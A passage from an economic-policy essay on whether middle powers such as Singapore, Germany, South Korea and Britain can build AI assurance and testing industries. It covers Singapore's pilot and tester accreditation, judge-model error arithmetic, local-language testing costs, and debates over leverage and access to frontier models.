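| Tester | Client | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Advai | CheckMate | Scam and fact checker |
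| AIDX | Synapxe | Health information assistant |
| Guardrails AI and PRISM Eval | Changi Airport Group | Concierge chatbot |
| PwC | Standard Chartered | Emails from wealth managers to clients |
| QuantPi | Unique | Investment research assistant |
| Resaro | Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant |
| SoftServe | Changi General Hospital | Summaries of medical reports |

About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, Britain and the US. The AI Verify Foundation doesn't list locations separately for testers and clients, but many of the testers' locations are easy to identify. Advai is from London, QuantPi from Saarbrücken, LatticeFlow from Zurich and PRISM Eval from Paris. Fairly AI is Canadian, and Guardrails AI, Parasoft and SoftServe have headquarters in the US.

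Foreign companies carried out at least seven of the pilot's 17 tests, and their clients included Singapore's airport and one of its public hospitals. The pilot did at least as much to help Singapore import assurance as to help it export assurance. That may be sensible for a small country that wants its testers to learn from better ones, but it doesn't yet amount to specialising in assurance.

### What the testers learned

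Ready-made benchmarks were of little use, and testers rarely ran them except to check public-facing products for harmful content. Nobody had the right test data, so testers usually wrote test cases for each product, and many added attacks or simulated conversations.

Companies still need testers because they can't simply download a benchmark, but a tester that writes new cases for every client can't spread the cost over many sales. The pilot also found that human experts were critical at every stage, which protects jobs but makes the work expensive.

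The foundation also advises testers to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. Suppose the triage assistant looks up a hospital guideline before rating each case. It might find the children's guideline for an adult patient and still happen to rate the case correctly as urgent. Testers would miss this fault if they checked only the rating. Checking the lookup as well would reveal it before it harmed another patient.

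Testers mostly marked answers either by hand or with another AI model as the judge. A judge model is fast and cheap, but its mistakes distort the result. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 4% of the correct ones. (These figures are invented.) The measured error rate is

0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 4% = 8.3%

Nearly half of the answers that the judge flags are fine. If people mark a sample of the same answers, the tester can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and correct the result:

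true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) ÷ (catch rate − false alarms) = (8.3% − 4%) ÷ (90% − 4%) = 5%

According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted cheaper testing, accreditation for testers, and enough standardisation that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Some of them sell testing, so their support for accreditation isn't surprising, but consistent results would help buyers at least as much.

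### From pilot to accreditation

In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report, according to the OECD database's entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The tester and the client keep the results confidential, and no regulator approves the product. Outsiders can therefore learn how Guardrails AI tested a clinical chatbot for junior doctors, but not whether or how often the chatbot suggested wrong doses.

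By May 2026, the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). That total goes back to February 2025 and includes 17 applications from the pilot, so the sandbox added only 13 in about ten months, a slower pace than the pilot's. The slowdown may not reflect weak demand, because the sandbox accepts only tests that teach the foundation something new, and a bank that wants an ordinary test has to buy one elsewhere.

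The 30 tests can't be counted as 30 sales, because AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) indicates that some testers may have worked for free in the hope of winning paying clients later. The foundation and IMDA planned to pay clients part of any testing fee, depending partly on whether the testing took place in Singapore.

Suppose a bank values a test at S$40,000 and the tester charges S$60,000. The bank will buy it only if the government pays more than S$20,000. If a London firm has to do the work in Singapore to qualify for the subsidy, it must send people or open an office there. The subsidy could therefore create jobs in Singapore even when foreign firms win the contracts. British funding for new methods doesn't bring testers customers in this way.

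Singapore then began to accredit firms, a step Britain had judged premature. On 14 October 2026 it named the first five, all of which had taken part in the pilot: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. To qualify, a firm must show technical competence, a track record, the capacity to deliver and sound finances (Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

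Britain had worried that assurance services are too varied for one set of requirements. Singapore addresses this by accrediting each firm only for particular kinds of test, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports. For example, a firm might qualify to check whether a chatbot leaks personal data, but not to test anything else. The accreditation lasts only a year, which limits how far it can fall behind the technology. This seems better than waiting for the market to settle down, since it may never do so.

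Singapore's accreditation programme still has weaknesses as a way to help exporters. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, firms pay no fees but must commit to doing business in Singapore. According to Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*, Advai and Ernst & Young had shown early interest. Neither is among the first five firms, though they may have applied later or not at all.

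The foundation is also separate from the Singapore Accreditation Council, whose accreditations other countries' bodies accept, so a Canadian hospital would have to know and trust the foundation itself. Singapore is also working on this problem through international standards. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. If other countries adopt it, laboratories could seek ordinary accreditation for standard tests, and buyers abroad would know what the results mean.

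The foundation's roles can also conflict. It accredits testers, introduces customers to them and wants their industry to grow. If an accredited firm did careless work, withdrawing its accreditation would make the programme look bad. The foundation charges no fee, so it at least doesn't need the firm's money.

Singapore may not mind much if its testers sell little abroad. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, hopes that a trusted environment will attract companies that build and use AI. If it does, the main benefit of the assurance firms would be the other business they bring to Singapore, such as research centres and bank offices.

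Singapore's government also published a kit in October for testing AI agents. It checks which tools an agent used and whether it respected its permissions, as well as the outcome. ST Engineering, a large Singaporean technology and defence company, plans to open a centre in 2027 to check the software in robots, drones and robotaxis. The company says it can look for weaknesses without the original source code. Foreign manufacturers would be natural customers once the centre opens.

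### Germany publishes a method, and Korea steers public buyers

In 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute near Bonn, published a detailed catalogue for assessing AI applications, with support from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. This was well before Britain had a roadmap.

An assessor first estimates how much harm an application could do in six areas: fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Where the harm could be serious, the developer sets targets, measurable if possible, and documents what it has done to meet them. The assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough, then looks for conflicts between the areas. For example, the Dublin company might make its triage assistant more reliable by storing more patient records, but this would weaken data protection.

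Assessors using the German method examine the application itself, so a hospital learns more from the result than from a certificate for the company's management system. But the developer still proposes the targets, and two assessors could disagree about whether a 3% miss rate is acceptable.

Anyone can download the catalogue, so it helps foreign laboratories as much as German ones. German firms may gain more from TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of several TÜV companies that turns the EU's AI law into testable criteria. The TÜV companies already have clients and operate inside the EU market.

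Singapore's pilot provides some evidence of German sales abroad. QuantPi tested an application made by Unique, a Swiss company. Another tester, AIQURIS, grew out of TÜV SÜD. Neither case shows that the Fraunhofer catalogue brought in the client, or that the client paid.

South Korea relies more on public buyers. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, directs public bodies to consider certified products first when they use AI in sensitive areas. This gives developers a reason to get certified that Britain's roadmap doesn't provide. The first customers will be Korean, but Prussia's boiler inspectors also began with work their own government encouraged.

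### Tests that miss caste and Kiswahili

Developing countries have a different opportunity, because tests written in rich countries often miss what goes wrong elsewhere. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report by Dias, draws on interviews with 20 assurance practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society, published the report. It produces its assurance series with Resaro (Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*), which sells AI testing and would gain if governments followed the advice.

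One of Dias's examples is BBQ, a well-known test of whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes about age, disability, gender, race, religion and several other characteristics. Caste isn't among them, so a model could do well on the test and still discriminate against low-caste loan applicants.

Evaluators in India had to do more than add a few questions about caste. They went through the original questions by hand, removing or changing some and adding others, and hired people to check that the new questions made sense in India. They translated the questions into seven languages by machine and had human translators check the results. They also had to devise new ways of scoring before they could test any models.

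Language causes trouble even when the questions are right. Threats and insults often use coded words that a foreign filter doesn't recognise. A judge model may also understand one language better than another. Suppose the hospital chatbot from the earlier example is wrong 5% of the time in both English and Kiswahili, but the judge catches only 60% of the wrong answers in Kiswahili. The measured error rate there is

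0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 4% = 6.8%

In English it was 8.3%. The chatbot looks safer in Kiswahili only because the judge reads Kiswahili badly, but a developer in San Francisco could easily take the result as good news. No one can see the mistake until Kiswahili speakers mark a sample.

In Singapore's programme, Vulcan tested an internal chatbot for the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. Staff might write in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, or Thai in Latin letters, so the test covered all four. A standard Thai benchmark could have missed half of these.

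Local knowledge doesn't guarantee work for local firms, however. AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* (2025) describes how Dynamo AI, an American company, tested a customer service chatbot for sensitive remarks about religion, race, politics and royalty. Dynamo AI and its client concluded that companies can't simply copy safeguards from one setting to another, but a foreign firm can evidently learn about a new setting or hire someone who knows it.

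### An export or low-paid work?

Red-teaming in local languages has attracted many volunteers and official interest. Singapore brought together more than 50 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries to test four models for cultural bias in languages other than English (MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*). An event like this finds faults and trains people, but it doesn't show that a developer would pay them a salary for the same work.

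The best-known price for related work is discouraging. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyan workers had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a safety filter. OpenAI paid their employer, the San Francisco company Sama, $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2, or roughly 11–16% of that. Sama said the price also covered costs such as managers and offices. The workers were labelling text rather than evaluating models, but a developer could pay for test answers to be marked in much the same way.

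How much a country earns depends on which part of the job it sells. Suppose three Kiswahili speakers each spend two minutes marking 2,000 answers from a health chatbot. That is 200 hours of work. At $2 an hour the speakers earn $400, and at the contract price their employer earns $2,500. If a Nairobi laboratory designed the test, hired the speakers and signed the report, it might charge $40,000. It could then sell a similar test to the next developer of a Kiswahili chatbot. (The hours and the laboratory's fee are invented.)

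The laboratory would need skills that are scarce and expensive. Dias reports that trained people often leave for better-paid jobs in rich countries, and that some certification bodies lack the money and staff to take on AI. Public budgets are also small. India initially allocated about $2 million and Brazil about $7 million, both well below even Canada's allocation.

Computing is a less serious obstacle for testing applications than for large model evaluations. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford evaluation of 30 models in 42 scenarios, which cost $38,001 for access to commercial models and took about 19,500 hours of processor time on open ones. A laboratory that tests one health chatbot needs only a small fraction of that money and processor time. It also needs a reliable internet connection, which only 38% of Africans had in 2024.

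Strict data laws could help local laboratories as well as burden them. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use complicated encryption and training methods because the law limits where personal data may go, which makes its work slower and more expensive. But if Kenyan patient records can't leave Kenya, a foreign tester may have to hire a Kenyan laboratory to use them.

Most developing countries don't require AI assurance. One of Dias's interviewees says the companies there that buy it mostly have clients abroad and want to satisfy foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. An Indian software company might hire an Indian tester because its German customer asks for evidence. Official statistics would record the test as a domestic sale, even though a foreign customer prompted it. This kind of work is a more promising start than marking answers for a few dollars, because the Indian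 tester deals with the client and keeps the fee.

For now, the evidence of low-paid labour is much stronger than the evidence of a local-language assurance industry. Automation will probably make the simplest work scarcer. The Indian evaluators already used machines for the first translation and people to check it. Choosing which prejudices to test for, or deciding whether a joke about a king is dangerous, should remain valuable for longer, as long as clients pay for judgement rather than per answer.

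### Who has sold anything abroad?

None of these programmes publishes its participants' export sales, so a ranking has to rely on named clients. A paid test for a foreign client would count most, a test that may have been free would count less, and a plan would not count.

| Rank | Programme | What it supports | Public money | Evidence of sales abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singapore | Tests of applications for banks, hospitals and other users | Introductions, free accreditation, planned subsidies for fees | Vulcan's test for a Thai banking group; payment not disclosed |
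| 2 | Germany | A public assessment method, useful to inspectors and developers | State support for the research | QuantPi's test for a Swiss company, with no known link to the method |
| 3 | South Korea | Certified products for public buyers | Public purchasing | None known from the programme |
| 4 | Britain | Professional skills and new testing methods | £11 million fund | None known from the roadmap |

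Singapore ranks first, narrowly. If Vulcan did the work in Singapore and the Thai group paid for it, the programme helped to arrange an export. The order of Korea and Britain is close to arbitrary, but Korea at least gives developers a reason to buy a certificate. India and Kenya aren't in the table because their foreign income comes from private contracts rather than a national assurance programme.

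Britain would come first if the ranking covered firms instead of programmes. Apollo works for OpenAI, and Faculty's team leads Accenture's work for Anthropic. But both firms had frontier labs as clients or partners before Britain's roadmap could have had much effect. Advai, a London testing firm, joined the pilot through Singapore's government seven months before Britain published the roadmap.

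## Whether the specialisation is worth choosing

A country could build a profitable assurance industry and still regret it, because the same engineers, money and diplomatic effort might have achieved more elsewhere. Whether the choice is worthwhile depends largely on what the country wants. Advocates of assurance often promise income, influence over how labs build AI, and assured access to the best models all together. But a firm that tests triage assistants for Irish hospitals can earn a good income without bringing Ireland that influence or access.

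### Assurance beside adoption and computing

Britain's AI assurance industry had a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024, which would reach about £2.8 billion in 2030 if it kept growing at its recent rate. The British government's central estimate of the gain from AI adoption in 2030 is £120 billion, so the £1.8 billion of growth in assurance would be worth as much as a 1.5% increase in that gain. At the bottom of the government's range, £55 billion, the equivalent increase would be 3.3%.

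Even this comparison overstates what assurance adds, because GVA counts everything the sector's workers produce, and they would produce something in other jobs too. If 12,500 people generate £81,000 each in assurance and would generate a hypothetical £70,000 each elsewhere, the country gains about £140 million from their working in assurance. The adoption estimate, by contrast, is meant to measure what AI adds to the economy.

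Spending on computing is larger still. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. At that rate, they would invest more in a day than British assurance produces in a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million (about £375 million) over its life. Connecting one such data centre to the grid a year sooner could therefore create as much value as Britain's 84 specialised assurance firms produce in a year, although a foreign owner might keep most of it.

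No country should choose assurance for its size, but it is cheap. Canada is spending £1.1 billion on its sovereign computing strategy, according to *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. That would cover AISI's regular budget for more than sixteen years. A government can easily afford both, but it may struggle more to find the people, because an engineer who can test a frontier model could also help a hospital or ministry use one.

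### Would the labs miss the evaluators?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that middle powers need a niche in the AI economy. As AI gets cheaper, the things it can't do by itself become more valuable. For example, if AI designed ten times as many promising drugs, countries with drug factories and hospitals that run clinical trials could charge more for the use of those facilities. Leicht wants each country to find such a bottleneck, so that the US has a reason to keep supplying it with AI. His examples include chipmaking equipment, industrial data, robotics and factories.

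Leicht doesn't discuss assurance, but his argument extends to it fairly naturally:

1. A country without a frontier lab needs to supply something that the AI powers want.
2. It can't match them at building frontier models.
3. As AI spreads, developers, customers and governments will need more outside checks.
4. They couldn't easily get those checks from anyone else.
5. They will therefore make concessions to keep the country's evaluators working.

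A sceptic can accept the first three premises and reject the fourth, and Leicht's own advice gives a reason to do so. He recommends a sector that is "not directly AI" and warns against relying on knowledge services that AI could replace or that could move cheaply to the US or China. Frontier evaluation is directly about AI, much of it can be automated, and most of the leading evaluators are already American.

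One way to test the fourth premise is to imagine that the supplier stops work. Chipmakers cut off by ASML could keep running the machines they have but couldn't buy more. Market share is only part of a supplier's power over its customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, customers' inventories, and the time needed to approve a new supplier or build new capacity.

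If London's frontier evaluators stopped work, OpenAI would lose Apollo, one of its four outside assessors. The other three assessors, along with CAISI and OpenAI's own staff, could take over much of the work. OpenAI could also release its models without the missing tests, unless a law or a commitment required them. Even under the EU's Code of Practice, looking for a replacement might delay a release by only four weeks, or not at all if OpenAI started early. Britain would be hurt more than the labs, because Apollo would lose its fees and AISI would lose its early view of new models.

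This test can understate what an evaluator is worth. If Apollo were the only team able to catch a certain kind of deception, losing it could be disastrous. But the lab might not notice Apollo's absence until something went wrong, so it would have little reason to make concessions beforehand.

Even an irreplaceable industry may not give a country much leverage. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, argues that ASML has given Europe almost none, because the US can retaliate over security, finance and trade. It proposes that middle powers bargain together, combining Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips, Canadian and Norwegian energy, and British talent and security expertise. British evaluators could contribute to such a coalition, but its leverage would come from the Dutch and the Koreans. The US could also break the coalition by offering individual members better terms.

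### Influence through findings

AISI has influenced labs by finding faults that they wanted to fix. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before release. AISI has also influenced other governments. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Britain's technology secretary says many countries want to learn from AISI's work.

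The UK's AI Security Institute can't make a lab delay a release, and its researchers don't learn how developers train their top models (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that foreign governments can't control frontier development and harm their own cause by trying. If a European rule becomes a serious burden, developers can ask Washington to fight it. American politicians may then dismiss AI safety as a foreign attempt to regulate their companies. Governments in middle powers may also distrust advisers who want to use scarce bargaining power on benefits for the whole world.

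Leicht mainly has laws, treaties and threats in mind, and his objection is weaker against free advice that a lab finds useful. He and AISI's admirers disagree about what happens when a finding is unwelcome. OpenAI had its own good reasons to fix weaknesses that might help someone build a biological weapon, so the GPT-5 case doesn't show that the company would have abandoned a profitable product because a British institute objected.

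### Benchmarks as leverage

A state could also write tests for others to run. Ireland's health service, for example, could pay emergency doctors to write a secret benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, and publish every major model's score. Labs like to advertise good scores, and for years their announcements featured MMLU, a test of 57 subjects that American academics published in 2020. The health service could then refuse to buy any triage assistant that scored below a set level. The Dublin company would have to build on a model that passed, so labs would have a commercial reason to pay for improving their models at triage.

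A lab's incentive to pass a test depends heavily on the size of the market that uses it. If passing would cost a lab €10 million and bring it €1 million in profit from Ireland but €40 million from the whole EU, Ireland would have to persuade its neighbours to use the same test to make passing worthwhile for the lab. A small country could still benefit without its neighbours if one lab's model already passed, because its companies could switch to that model.

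Few middle powers have laws that put direct pressure on labs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions studied places a binding duty to evaluate on model developers. Where duties exist, they mostly fall on companies that buy or use AI. A purchasing rule for hospitals is therefore more realistic than a national licence for models.

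Schwab and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether one market's rules change AI elsewhere. Some argue that a lab can sell the same model everywhere and just write extra documents for the strict market. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market costs too much.

A minimum score on the Irish benchmark would require better answers as well as better documents, but a lab might meet it with a version tuned for Irish hospitals. That would benefit Irish patients and leave the lab's main model unchanged. Labs might also train their models for the test without making them better at triage. A benchmark is a cheap way to get better products for a country's own hospitals, but it brings in hardly any export income, and there is no strong reason to expect it to change how labs handle dangerous capabilities.

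### A broker between Washington and Beijing

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that assurance has political value. Large models are too complex to explain fully, and companies and governments keep many details secret, so people have to rely on audits and certificates. The US and China can't verify each other's claims, so a technically capable state with ties to both could gain influence by vouching for systems and translating between rival sets of rules. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India.

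Tran doesn't claim that a position between the two powers leads directly to leverage. Tran's cases mostly concern diplomacy, trade and standards, such as Singapore's framework for governing AI, which industry groups have adopted as a template. None involves a Singaporean inspection of an American or Chinese frontier model.

A broker needs both sides to trust it, and close ties to one side may make the other distrust it. CEPA quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, calling its partnership with the US government "very robust". The partnership builds on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance led by the US. Bradley can imagine sharing warnings about catastrophic risks with China, but Chinese officials would have good reason not to let a member of that alliance inspect their models.

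Singapore looks more neutral, but staying neutral may get harder. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* warns that the great powers may offer AI through exclusive deals. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the US State Department tells recipients that they can't combine Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters, which reported the draft in August 2026, couldn't establish whether the department would send it. South Korea, one of Tran's possible brokers, is already in Pax Silica.

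Technology could also make brokers less important. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can prove facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights or data. The aim is to reduce the need for political trust, which a neutral country would be selling.

Somebody still has to build these tools, and Tom Milton argues in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that Britain should do it. He estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on developing them for international agreements and has about 15 engineers working on them full time. A £10 million project would therefore put Britain in the lead. Milton would benefit, because he runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops this technology, but £10 million is a small sum for a government to risk. However, the United States and China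 would each want to examine every detail of a device before trusting it, and could then build their own. Britain might therefore earn a place in the negotiations but have no power to hold them up.

An agreement might not need a neutral country. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral body set standards and that authorised auditors test every model, including open Chinese ones. The US could enforce this through the American platforms that host those models and authorise American auditors.

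### What secures access to the best models

A country can have excellent access for testing models and still lack the models its economy needs. For example, AISI's permission to examine Claude Mythos in April 2026 didn't entitle British banks or hospitals to use it.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, treats this wider access as the priority. A small gap between models matters most in defence and in markets where the leader takes nearly everything. Washington can also use access as a diplomatic tool. The essay cites a report that the US treasury secretary told Japan's government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. It recommends that middle powers keep seeking American models while building their own as a fallback.

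The essay's main historical example is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank judged that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 it described the Korean company POSCO as the world's most efficient producer. A country can therefore create an advantage it doesn't yet have. This supports specialising in assurance as much as building national models, though one success is weak evidence of how often such attempts fail. POSCO also didn't need its rivals' approval to keep making steel, whereas a frontier evaluator needs continuing permission from the lab it tests.

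In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend several layers of protection against a sudden loss of access: negotiated guarantees, running models on domestic computers, open-weight models, shared regional capacity, skilled people and basic cyber security. They do not list exporting assurance as one of these protections.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests that a country could let a lab build a gigawatt of data centres within one or two years in exchange for a promise that the country's businesses would get the same models as American businesses. If Washington later tried to restrict access, the lab would have a reason to object because its investment would be at risk. Leicht's estimates elsewhere imply that a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. A lab with that much at stake would lobby much harder than one that risked losing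 a $1.5 million evaluation.

Such a deal could still fail. Leicht recalls that American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a British-American technology deal. But he also sees a role for assurance, because companies that want restricted models will probably have to meet American standards for security and for ties to China. Local auditors could check a Korean bank or a British power company against those standards, if the US government accepted their work. Their customers would be domestic companies that want access, rather than frontier labs.

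Leicht doubts that any deal would hold if frontier AI became decisive and the US remained unreliable. For that case, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out a joint project by middle powers to build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. He doesn't expect it to happen, and thinks these countries will have to manage their dependence through deals instead. He also rejects building a model that stays a few months behind the frontier, which is roughly the fallback that *Against Comparative Advantage* favours. The two papers disagree about how useful a slightly weaker model would be in a crisis. Such a model would probably be good enough for a triage assistant, but it might not stop a cyberattack that used the best model.

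The joint project would hurt assurance firms, because many of their evaluators would presumably leave for the higher pay. Leicht budgets $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or about $3.3 million per person per year, which is seven times what AVERI budgets per person.

A country that depends on foreign AI still needs people who can judge what it buys. Chatham House recommends that even states that align fully with one superpower keep enough expertise to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, in case the terms get worse. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends that countries combine several import deals with less advanced models of their own, and someone would have to test whether one model could replace another. This is a strong argument for having evaluators, but they could all work for their own government and companies without exporting their services.

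### Assurance in the service of adoption

The RUSI paper puts adoption first because models near the frontier are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. It still treats assurance as worthwhile, and two of the five parts of its proposed British-Canadian partnership involve shared verification and joint testing.

Assurance can speed up adoption when users hold back because they lack trust. Better checks will help if Irish hospitals hesitate because they can't tell good triage assistants from bad ones, but more auditors will only add to the cost if the hospitals lack modern computers or time to train nurses. Where lack of trust is the obstacle, the benefit could be large. Raising Britain's gain from adoption by 2% would be worth £2.4 billion in 2030, nearly as much as the whole assurance sector would produce that year if its recent trend continued.

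Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on AI for hospitals, electricity grids, railways, ports and telecommunications. Trust may matter most in these sectors, because buyers care about who controls a system and which country's law applies. Middle powers would struggle to compete with China on price, since China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. But a railway operator may refuse a cheap Chinese controller on security grounds, and it will want someone it trusts to check the alternative.

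Public buyers could provide much of the demand. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. If 1% of that went on AI systems and 2% of the AI spending paid for outside checks (both shares are invented), assessors would earn €400 million a year. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to open such purchases to each other's suppliers. It names Britain, Canada, India, Australia and the Nordic countries, but not Singapore, as possible later members. British assessors would have good reason to want their government to join early.

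Assessors of this kind would be harder to replace than frontier evaluators. They would need to know how a particular railway works, and the operator might not be allowed to switch on a new system until a licensed assessor approved it. But if the assessors stopped work, the railway and its passengers would suffer long before OpenAI did. The country would gain income and safer trains but little influence over the labs.
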